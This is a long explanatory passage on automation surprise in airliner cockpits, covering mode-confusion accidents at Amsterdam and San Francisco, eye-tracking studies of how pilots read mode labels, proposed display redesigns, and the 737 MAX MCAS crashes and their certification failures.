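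Until that warning, most of the crew's clues were things that did not happen. The thrust levers did not move forward, and the label did not change. Dekker argues that people are bad at noticing such non-events, especially when the system has been behaving as expected. Selecting vertical speed should have produced the label "MCP SPD". An expert might have noticed earlier that it had not, but the first officer was on his 17th flight in a 737 and was unlikely to know offhand which label to expect. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), a NASA scientist's account of automation surprise as a continuing problem, proposes a remedy that would apply here, which is for automation to indicate both upcoming changes of state and when the conditions for an expected change are missing.

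The crew had noticed the faulty altimeter earlier in the descent. Dekker thinks they believed they had isolated it by using the right-hand autopilot and flight computer, which have their own altimeter. But the automatic throttle always took its height from the faulty left one. Boeing's manuals and training materials for pilots did not mention this, and the captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. Separate labels for the two modes would have given the crew a better chance, but the crew might still have needed time to work out why the automatic throttle had switched to its landing mode at 2,000 feet.

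Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board differ on how much to blame the crew. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed the approach or that their teamwork had broken down. The Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances". According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, these included the controller's handling of the flight and the altimeter, but also the crew's failure to follow procedures and to abandon the approach.

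### San Francisco, 2013

The pilots of Asiana 214 could see the runway clearly, and the cockpit display labelled the active mode unambiguously. Their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), he selected a mode called flight level change, labelled "FLCH SPD", which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set for a possible go-around. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

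The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the automatic throttle changed to "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the new label. The pilot flying apparently still expected the throttle to control the speed, because he misunderstood how it behaves when a pilot overrides it in this mode.

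For a time, this error also had no obvious effect. At 500 feet the aircraft had just slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots, but its engines were still at idle and it was descending too fast. The throttle had been in HOLD since before that point. At about 200 feet, the crew noticed that they were low and slow. This was about 15 seconds later, based on the descent rate the NTSB gives for 500 feet. They began a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

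The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of speed, the pilot's unintended loss of automatic speed control and the late go-around. It listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors, along with fatigue and training. The effect of the flight director switches shows how hard the system was to predict. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching one back on. On this flight, the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the throttle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots.

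The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has more height and time. The NTSB wanted an alert that accounts for altitude and engine response time. Like the ground warning missing at Strasbourg, it would alert pilots to the danger even if they didn't know which mode had caused it.

### What accident reports can establish

These accidents show that a crew can have the correct mode on display and still lose the aircraft. They are much weaker evidence that the display caused the loss, or that a better one would have prevented it. Each crew also had other problems. Three had awkward instructions from air traffic control. At Amsterdam and San Francisco, one of the pilots was training under an instructor, and the San Francisco instructor was on his first flight in that role. The four cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of a mode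 label from that of inexperience or a broken altimeter.

Investigators also choose their cases by outcome. Nobody knows how many A320 crews set "-33" by mistake before 1992 and corrected it within seconds. Learmount's article on an FAA review of automation in 1996 gives some reason to think the mistake was common, because confusion between these two modes was the most frequent mode confusion in the Airbus cases. But the reviewers also drew those cases from accidents and serious incidents. Such a collection would rarely include cases in which the display worked and the crew noticed the wrong number at once.

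Knowing the outcome affects how investigators read the evidence. The aircraft's descent towards the mountain at Strasbourg looks obvious to someone who knows where the mountain is. The Commission of Investigation acknowledged that, after nearly two years of work, it might understand the events very differently from how people understood them at the time. Dekker adds that a record of what people did never fully settles why they did it. For example, all three explanations for the Nagoya captain's instructions fit the recording, but each would call for a different remedy. If he didn't know that the autopilots were on, a more prominent display of their status might have helped. If he thought he could overpower them, he needed better training or an autopilot that gave way.

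The French Commission of Investigation made some safety recommendations on points it had been unable to confirm, or that had no direct connection with the accident, because it wanted doubt to favour safety. This is sensible for preventing accidents, since adding two zeros to a display is a minor burden compared with another crash. But a reader who treats every recommendation as a finding about the cause will overestimate how much the investigators knew.

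### The FAA working group's figures

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers a larger set of cases. The working group wrote it for the FAA, and its members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines and universities and included Sarter and Woods. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports from pilots and air traffic staff. It also used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The figures most relevant to automation surprise are counts of different things.

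| Figure | Share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 per cent | The 26 accidents | Cases citing an error in selecting a mode |
| About 25 per cent | The 26 accidents | Cases in which pilots were overconfident in the automation |
| Over 50 per cent | The 26 accidents | Cases in which pilots were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over |
| Over 40 per cent | Poor or marginal ratings that observers gave pilots for using automation in climb or descent | Ratings to which the pilots' use of modes contributed |

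The 27 per cent, or seven accidents, is for mode errors, not automation surprises. The Amsterdam crew's surprise would not count as a mode error, for example, because a false altimeter reading put the throttle into the wrong mode. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some accidents more than once.

These percentages also do not apply to accidents in general. The Working Group picked cases relevant to how crews use automation and warned readers against treating its figures as overall frequencies. It also coded earlier investigators' reports without reanalysing the events, so any hindsight in those reports carried over. None of the four accidents described here is in the set, which was limited to accidents after the FAA's 1996 review with final reports by July 2009. The Dutch pilots' estimate of about three surprises a year is a more direct measure of surprise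 in ordinary flying, though it relies on memory.

The observers' data avoid part of the selection problem, since most of those flights ended normally. However, the 40 per cent is a share of poor ratings, not of flights. It comes from a sample of more than 2,200 written accounts, which covered poor, marginal and outstanding use of automation but not ordinary use.

Those accounts also contain the group's most useful evidence on mode displays. Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change and cross-check it with each other. The Working Group found that crews who did this correctly could still become confused about the mode and end up off their intended path. The crews who avoided confusion knew more than the procedures required and discussed in advance what the automation would do. Several airlines said they had emphasised mode awareness so heavily that pilots paid too little attention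 to the flight path. An observer can hear a callout but would have to track the pilot's eyes to find out whether the pilot read the label first.

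## Eye-tracking of the mode display and attempts to redesign it

An eye-tracker records where a person is looking, so it can show whether a pilot looked at a mode label at all, and whether they did so before calling it out. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the FAA, reviews 20 eye-tracking studies of pilots, only five of which collected data on how pilots monitor automation. The most informative of the five is an experiment that Nadine Sarter ran with Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois, because they planted wrong modes for the pilots to find.

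### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator

Mumaw (2000) describes the set-up in *What's it doing now?*, a talk given before the results were in. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a simulated 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. Afterwards, the researchers tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

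The pilots spent 31 per cent of their time looking at the main flight display, 25 per cent looking at the navigation map and 2.5 per cent looking at the mode labels at the top of the main display. They much preferred to watch the airspeed, altitude and other direct readings of what the aircraft was doing. They often failed to check the labels after selecting a mode themselves, and often missed changes that the automation made.

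An average glance at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds, so looking at them 2.5 per cent of the time amounts to more than 200 glances an hour, or about one every 16 seconds. The pilots looked at the labels fairly regularly, but often not when a mode had just changed.

The pilots also sometimes looked at the mode labels without noticing that the mode was wrong. Three times during the flight, once in the climb and twice in the descent, the researchers made the display show a mode that did not belong at that point. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the labels. Only one of them noticed the wrong mode, on one occasion.

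These false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew, which makes the result less damning. A pilot who could see the aircraft climbing normally had good evidence that nothing was wrong. But another planted event did affect the flight. The researchers had a controller change the cruise altitude, and when the pilot typed in the new one, the autopilot entered a mode labelled "VNAV ALT". In this mode the aircraft does not start its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step.

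*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label but did nothing, and seven apparently never looked at it. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level. A brighter label might have helped the seven, but the nine had already seen the label and needed to know what "VNAV ALT" meant for the descent.

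### Two-pilot crews and call-outs

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of 12 professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, using Boeing 737 displays. Sarter's report gives their results for 418 mode changes, of which the pilots commanded 247 and the automation made 171. Pilots looked at the mode display within 10 seconds of 47 per cent of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 per cent. They never visually checked the remaining 40 per cent. These results did not differ significantly between changes the pilots commanded and changes the automation made.

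The pilot flying checked 56 per cent of the changes and the other pilot checked 65 per cent. The other pilot missed 35 per cent, so the two together cannot have missed more than that. If the figures cover the same kinds of changes, the 40 per cent must therefore describe individual pilots, not crews. A crew probably does better than either pilot alone, but these figures don't show by how much.

Boeing's own research produced a similar figure. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes it as finding that 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box briefly appears around each new label. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because detecting a change is not the same as looking at it. Still, the finding suggests that briefly highlighting the label is not enough.

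These results help explain why crews who call out every mode change can still become confused. A pilot who has just pressed a button knows which label should appear and can call it out without reading the display. At Amsterdam, calling out "MCP SPD" from memory would have hidden the fact that the label never appeared.

Other studies in Sarter's report give higher figures for how much pilots look at the labels. In an Airbus A340 simulator, the pilots flying spent 4.7 per cent of their time on them. In a NASA simulator, at least one crew member was looking at them about 12 per cent of the time, and the monitoring pilot glanced at them every 4.1 seconds on average. The NASA figure covers both pilots and comes entirely from approaches, when modes change often and matter most, so it doesn't clearly contradict the 2.5 per cent. But it does show that pilots don't always neglect the mode display.

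Nobody has established how long pilots need to look at an instrument to monitor it well. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that pilots in the same study can differ by a factor of two or more in how long they look at an instrument. Comparing good and bad performers doesn't give a consistent answer either. In one study of manual approaches, the four best pilots spent more time than the others on the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. In another study, where pilots used the autopilot, those who spent more time on the attitude indicator tended to perform worse, and the pilots who relied on it continued an approach they should have abandoned.

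Sarter's project also included focus groups with 12 aviation professionals and meetings with airlines that plan to use eye-trackers in training. It concludes that existing guidance describes what good monitoring should achieve but is vague about how pilots should do it. An airline that trained its pilots to look at the mode display more often would be guessing that this was the right use of their time.

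### What a glance can and cannot show

A pilot can look at a label while thinking about something else, such as a complicated radio message or an upcoming holiday. Mumaw and Billman also describe inattentional blindness, in which people miss something unexpected right where they are looking. In the best-known demonstration, almost half of the people following the action in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Similarly, a pilot checking that the wing flaps are set for takeoff can see the setting that should be there instead of the actual one, as happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022.

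Someone who notices a label may take in very little of it. In another study that Sarter covers, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked them to recall their instruments. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could often say that some mode was engaged, but not which one. They had looked a fraction of a second longer at the readings they remembered correctly.

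Even a pilot who reads the label correctly needs something to compare it with. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten very experienced pilots about difficult situations and concluded that monitoring is mostly making sense of the flight, and that what pilots expect to find guides where they look. Suppose a controller holds an aircraft at cruising altitude past the point where it should have started down. A skilled pilot knows that the aircraft is now above its planned path, and so expects the label "VNAV SPD" when the descent begins and "VNAV PTH" when the aircraft gets back to the path. If "VNAV PTH" is late, the pilot learns that the aircraft may miss its next altitude limit. A pilot without these expectations could read the same label at the same moment and not realize this.

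This probably explains why so few pilots noticed the planted modes. Each label was a normal one in the wrong place, so only a pilot who expected a specific label there could notice that it was wrong.

Pilots can also be aware of something without looking straight at it. Mumaw and Billman point out that peripheral vision picks up movement, such as a fast-changing altitude scale or the other pilot reaching for a control. A pilot may also hear a colleague call out a mode or remember selecting it. The 40 per cent of changes that pilots never checked is therefore not a measure of mode confusion. However, small text labels are hard to read with peripheral vision, and memory doesn't help with a change that the automation makes unexpectedly.

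The length of a look is ambiguous too. The NASA crews rarely looked at the labels for more than eight seconds, and when they did, they seemed unsure what a label meant. A long look can therefore be a sign of confusion, but the 777 pilots' slightly longer looks were associated with better memory. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best evidence of a pilot's awareness may be taking the right action, and recommend combining this with eye data and questions about what the pilot knows. The "VNAV ALT" result is convincing because it rests on both eye data and the pilots' actions.

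### Labels that describe the aircraft's behaviour

A redesigned mode display could make changes easier to notice or make the modes easier to understand. In *The integrated mode management interface*, a report to NASA on a proposed redesign, Hutchins says the pilot's job includes understanding what a mode does, planning which one to use, and anticipating the changes the automation will make. A strip of labels gives little help with planning or anticipation.

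*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) describes how NASA and its industry partners tested a display designed to help pilots understand vertical guidance. They first surveyed 203 pilots who flew the MD-11, a large three-engine jet. Only 59 per cent said they usually or always used the mode display to monitor vertical guidance, compared with 98 per cent for the speed scale and 94 per cent for the altitude scale. These answers are consistent with the eye-tracking results.

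The survey also suggested that pilots needed to know the aim behind the aircraft's behaviour, which the mode display did not show. MD-11 pilots often reported that the aircraft slowed down too early or chose speeds they could not predict. The guidance software used 289 rules to choose speed and altitude targets and the means of reaching them. The display showed only these targets and means. "PITCH" meant that the aircraft was controlling its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and "IDLE" meant that the engines were at idle. Pilots saw this pair of labels for more than three kinds of behaviour. The new display replaced the pair with one label for what the aircraft was trying to do.

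| Situation | What the aircraft does | Existing labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has started down late and is above its planned path | Speeds up to return to the path quickly | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| The planned path is too steep for the chosen speed | Holds its speed and waits for the path to become shallower | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

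In the existing version, the rows differ only in target speed. The difference matters to a pilot because an aircraft in a late descent may speed up unexpectedly and is more likely to miss an altitude limit.

Feary and colleagues tested the new display with 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. The first group used the existing display without extra training, and the second used it after about two hours of computer-based training on vertical guidance. The third had the same training and used the new display. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle, which the researchers stopped eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a particular event. The pilots also had to build the next mode display from sliding strips of labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

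| Task | Existing display, no training | Existing display, training | New display, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the next mode display | 79 | 86 | 91 |
| Identify the current behaviour | 60 | 70 | 83 |
| Identify the altitude target after the next event | 64 | 79 | 96 |
| All quiz questions about the next event | 79 | 77 | 83 |

The pilots with the new display did best on every measure, although they had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the untrained group. They liked the display, and most wanted it on their aircraft. A few wished it still showed whether pitch or thrust was controlling the speed.

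It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the display. No group used the new display without training, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. In the quizzes, the only pairwise differences that were statistically reliable were between the new display with training and the old one without it. The group with the new display was reliably better than both others at building the next mode display, but its task was easier because it had to choose one behaviour label, while the others had to choose two control modes. The quiz on current behaviour used the same names as the new labels, so these pilots could answer partly by matching words. The altitude question is less open to this objection, so the result of 96 against 79 is encouraging, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically reliable.

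The test also left out the more confusing situations in which the pilot controls some functions and the computer controls others. The researchers stopped the simulator to ask about the modes, which gave the pilots a reason to look at them. They measured what pilots could work out from the labels once prompted, but not workload, so the experiment can't show whether a busy pilot would notice "LATE DESCENT" appearing.

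### Green borders around the instruments

A later design did the opposite and moved the signal to where pilots already look. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) kept the labels of a Boeing 777 but added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when the automation was controlling it. On the normal display, a pilot who wants to know what is controlling the speed has to read the throttle label, work out whether that mode controls speed, and if it doesn't, read the pitch label. With the border, the pilot should only need to glance at the airspeed.

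The researchers recorded an approach to London's Gatwick airport in a commercial flight simulation program and made a second version of the video with the borders added. Twenty participants watched both versions. They had to call out every change in the mode labels and every change of 10 knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude, which kept them busy. The mode changes were unusual ones that pilots would be unlikely to anticipate.

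Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without them. With the borders, their average ratings fell from 58 to 51 on a 100-point scale for mental demand, and from 56 to 48 for effort. Ratings of time pressure also fell, while ratings of frustration did not change significantly. Participants' pupils were smaller with the borders, another sign of lower workload.

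This is good evidence that the borders help people notice changes, at least when they have been told to watch for them. But participants only had to report that the text had changed, and Li and colleagues deliberately did not test whether participants knew what the mode meant. They describe the result as better situation awareness, although they tested only perception, the first of its three parts. They also interpret the shorter looks at the new display as faster understanding. That is possible, but the 777 pilots in the recall study remembered more when they looked slightly longer.

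The participants' flying experience also ranged from 40 to 11,000 hours. Someone with 40 hours has far less experience than an airline pilot, and may benefit more from a prominent cue than an expert who already has a routine for scanning the instruments. The lower workload was for watching a video, not for flying the aircraft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prominent cue can distract pilots from other tasks, and that pilots used to the old display might misread the new one.

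The design might have helped at San Francisco, where the throttle stopped controlling the speed and the crew did not notice the label "HOLD". The green border around the airspeed, which pilots check often, would have disappeared. But pilots can be slow to notice that something has disappeared. In Sarter and Woods's earlier 737-300 experiment, some took several minutes to notice the loss of the glideslope marker. A border that changed colour when nothing was controlling the speed would probably be safer, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

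Mumaw also noted in the talk that pilots select modes on a panel at the top of the instrument board, under the windscreen, but have to confirm them on a display lower down. A mode display next to the selector buttons would let pilots confirm the mode where they are already looking. It would help less with indirect mode changes, since pilots have no reason to be looking at the panel when those happen. Sound can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which continuous sounds kept people informed about one task while interfering with their other tasks.

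In one experiment, the borders helped people notice that a mode had changed. In the other, the behaviour labels, together with training, helped pilots understand what the aircraft was doing and would do next. Of the pilots who missed the descent in the 747-400 experiment, seven did not look, and a border around the altitude might have prompted them to, provided it changed when the mode did. A label such as "will not descend" would have been more useful to the nine who looked and did nothing. Combining the two seems an obvious next step, but the benefits might not add up, because a cue that catches the eye also takes attention from something else.

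### A separate display to interpret the modes

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, argues that good redesigns have failed to reach the cockpit mainly for economic reasons. Pilots need a qualification called a type rating for each type of airliner, and airlines save money when a new version of an aircraft can share the old version's rating. Changing a basic display puts the shared rating at risk, adds training costs, and makes it less certain that regulators will approve the aircraft.

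Mumaw therefore proposes keeping the existing mode display unchanged and adding an "interpreter" display beside it. The new display would use simple graphics to show what the autopilot is doing now and what it will do next, which would answer two of Wiener's three questions. It could be fitted to aircraft already in service, which matters because airliners fly for decades. Mumaw had told the 2000 meeting that improvements would affect safety only if they went on the models then in production.

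The proposed interpreter is meant to help pilots understand the automation by sparing them some of the work of translating labels into behaviour. Mumaw describes the design principles and some initial evaluation, which is an early stage for a cockpit display. Unlike a redesigned mode display, an add-on gives pilots one more thing to look at while leaving the old labels in place. The seven pilots who never looked at "VNAV ALT" would have benefited only if they had looked at the interpreter, either because they were more inclined to check a picture of the coming descent than a label or because something drew their attention to it in time.

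## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hidden function and competing alerts

Mumaw's interpreter display would explain mode labels that cockpits already have. In 2018 and 2019, two crews lost control of Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of an automatic function that had no label and that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. The accidents killed 346 people. The false sensor reading that triggered the function also set off several alerts about less urgent problems, but none of them identified the function.

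### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the aircraft stalls. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that countered this tendency by pushing the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS to meet a rule that the controls must not get lighter as a stall approaches. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training.

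MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees nose-down over about nine seconds. The stabiliser is the same large tail surface that the autopilots had moved at Nagoya.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, a routine action called trimming. But trimming also reset MCAS, and if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. With a broken sensor, the reading stayed high and the cycle could repeat without limit. Two activations were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit if the pilot did not reverse them.

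Pulling back on the control column, the natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not stop MCAS. On a 737, pulling back normally blocks any electrical nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back. Barshi, Degani and colleagues treat this as a mode problem in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The same pull stops a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, and the pilot has no way to tell which of them is moving the stabiliser. In these terms, MCAS switching on was an indirect mode change that the mode display did not show.

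The reliable way to stop MCAS was with two cutout switches behind the thrust levers, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor so that pilots have to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Using these switches was already part of the procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which is one reason Boeing thought pilots did not need to know about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual and the training, arguing that it worked in the background and needed no input from pilots, and the FAA agreed. That month, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing also decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall at low speed. The original version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees.

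### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor on the captain's side that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The flight lasted about 11 minutes. The table lists the main alerts from the first four minutes, timed from the first officer's call to raise the nose for takeoff.

| Time | Alert or event |
|---|---|
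| 2 seconds | The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall. It shook for most of the flight |
| 4 seconds | A warning about the takeoff settings sounded briefly |
| 11 seconds | The first officer called out a brake warning and a message that the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed |
| 39 seconds | He called out a message that their altitude displays disagreed |
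| 2 minutes | A recorded voice warned of a steep bank. The flaps finished retracting, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds |
| 2 minutes 27 seconds | The voice warned of low airspeed, although both displays showed more than 300 knots |
| 3 minutes 32 seconds | The first officer called out a light for the system that sets how heavy the controls feel |

The KNKT traced the shaking column, the two disagreement messages and the last light to the single bad sensor. The disagreement messages were accurate, but the crew still had to work out which side was wrong and why. About a minute into the flight, the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not know them from memory and took almost four minutes to find the checklist and start reading. Pilots using the checklist compare each airspeed with a table once the aircraft is flying steadily, and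 distrust a reading more than 20 knots off. MCAS kept the aircraft from flying steadily, and the two displays differed by only about 15 knots.

After the first activation, the crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. They then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain kept countering it with the thumb switches but never mentioned this to the first officer, and the KNKT could not tell whether he realised how much he was trimming. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little and tried to hold the nose up by force. The first officer was eventually pulling with 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the certification rules, but the aircraft still dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

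The cockpit did give one direct sign of MCAS at work. Two large trim wheels between the pilots turn whenever the stabiliser moves. But the bad sensor that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake, and the KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking could have drowned out the sound of the wheels.

The crew also lacked an alert that Boeing had meant to include. A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" should have appeared when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The message would have identified the sensor problem but not MCAS, and its checklist contained no actions for pilots. It might have helped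 more on the ground, by leading the engineers to check the sensor.

### The flight the night before

A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the previous evening, with the same fault and many of the same alerts. These pilots did not know about MCAS either, but they survived. The captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer before departure. Early in the flight he gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot sitting behind them warned that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and they used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

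So pilots could stop MCAS without knowing that it existed, if they noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself. However, this crew had an extra pilot and a useful briefing, and still took more than three minutes to do so.

Their incomplete understanding also affected the next flight. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the airspeed message, the altitude message and the feel light. He left out the shaking column, which he thought the airspeed problem had caused, and the use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the air lines that feed the instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still in place.

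### Ethiopian 302

In a November 2018 emergency directive, the FAA warned 737 MAX operators what a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could do, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019. According to Barshi and colleagues, the crew supposedly knew about MCAS and the procedure for disabling it.

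Shortly after takeoff, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the first officer's. The captain's control column began to shake, the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution light came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain countered only part of this with trim. He fully countered the next activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

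The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

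Much as at Nagoya, the automation's effect on the stabiliser remained after the crew had switched the automation off. The pilots apparently identified the right switches, but only after the aircraft had become hard to control. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, found that MCAS's repeated commands were the most probable cause, but the NTSB contested the report two days later, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

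The two crews needed different information from a display. The label "MCAS" would have meant nothing to the Lion Air pilots. They needed a message that the stabiliser was moving because of a suspect sensor and that the cutout switches would stop it. The Ethiopian crew may have known this already, but they needed to know how far out of trim the aircraft was before they disconnected the motor that could correct it most easily. Either crew might have missed one more message among the existing alerts.

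### The case for invisible automation

Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as a deliberate seeing-through design, meant to work unnoticed. Their evidence includes emails between Boeing and the FAA about removing MCAS from the manual and training materials. Boeing had also considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but later merged it with the failure light of an older trim system. Boeing's motives were partly commercial. The minutes of a company meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Skraaning and colleagues think the designers may also have worried about giving pilots too many indications, but admit the record contains little evidence of this.

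They repeat their warning that showing everything would overload operators, which they say happened in one of their own nuclear simulator experiments, and they don't conclude that designers should make every function visible. They also suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had needed several sensors to agree, maintenance had been better, and the rest of the cockpit had not overloaded the crew.

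There is a good argument against continuously displaying a reliable function, but it doesn't apply to a flag that appears when sensors disagree or to a description in the manual. Pilots gain little from watching a reliable function work, and each added indication takes attention from the others. Bad angle-of-attack readings were also rare. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings during or just after takeoff, mostly caused by sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. At about one event per ten million hours, almost no pilot would ever have needed a permanent MCAS display. But a disagreement flag would stay off on nearly every flight, and a page in the manual takes up no space in the cockpit.

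MCAS also differed from stability control in cars because Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and correct a failure within seconds, but their manuals and training did not cover MCAS.

### What certification assumed about pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity, so it did not have to do the more detailed failure analyses and could let MCAS depend on one sensor. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, trim away the extra force immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory. It took these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its aircraft.

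Boeing checked the hazard rating by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The test did not include a faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and no messages about airspeed or altitude appeared. The NTSB found that Boeing did not consider, in these tests or in its written assessment, how the other alerts might affect the pilots' response. The KNKT adds that Boeing never simulated repeated activations, or one that reached the later limit of 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's account differs somewhat on the 2.5-degree limit, since it describes pilots re-evaluating the hazard in a simulator after Boeing revised MCAS.

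On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, about as fast as Boeing had assumed. But he did not trim until MCAS had finished its ten-second movement, and he took eight seconds to trim during the second activation. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in bursts, whereas a typical runaway stabiliser moves continuously. It stopped when the pilot trimmed and then paused for five seconds, so a pilot could easily have thought that each correction had solved the problem.

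The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers reassess the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners, taking every possible alert into account. It also asked for better methods of testing how pilots respond to failures, and for standards for diagnostic tools that show crews which problem to deal with first.

These findings are strong evidence that Boeing's tests were unrealistic, but weaker evidence of how much the alerts contributed to the accidents, because every crew that faced a faulty MCAS also faced the alerts. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The crew on the night before the Lion Air accident coped with similar alerts, so the alerts alone did not make recovery impossible.

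### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Boeing announced in 2019 that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never push the nose down so far that pilots could not hold it up with the control column. These software changes make MCAS less dangerous when it fails, but none of them shows pilots when it is acting. Boeing also told pilots that MCAS exists and promised to update the manuals and training.

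The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with the new software, a working "AOA DISAGREE" message, revised checklists and simulator training that covered MCAS. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. The 737's alerting system did not meet this standard, which is close to what the NTSB had asked for.

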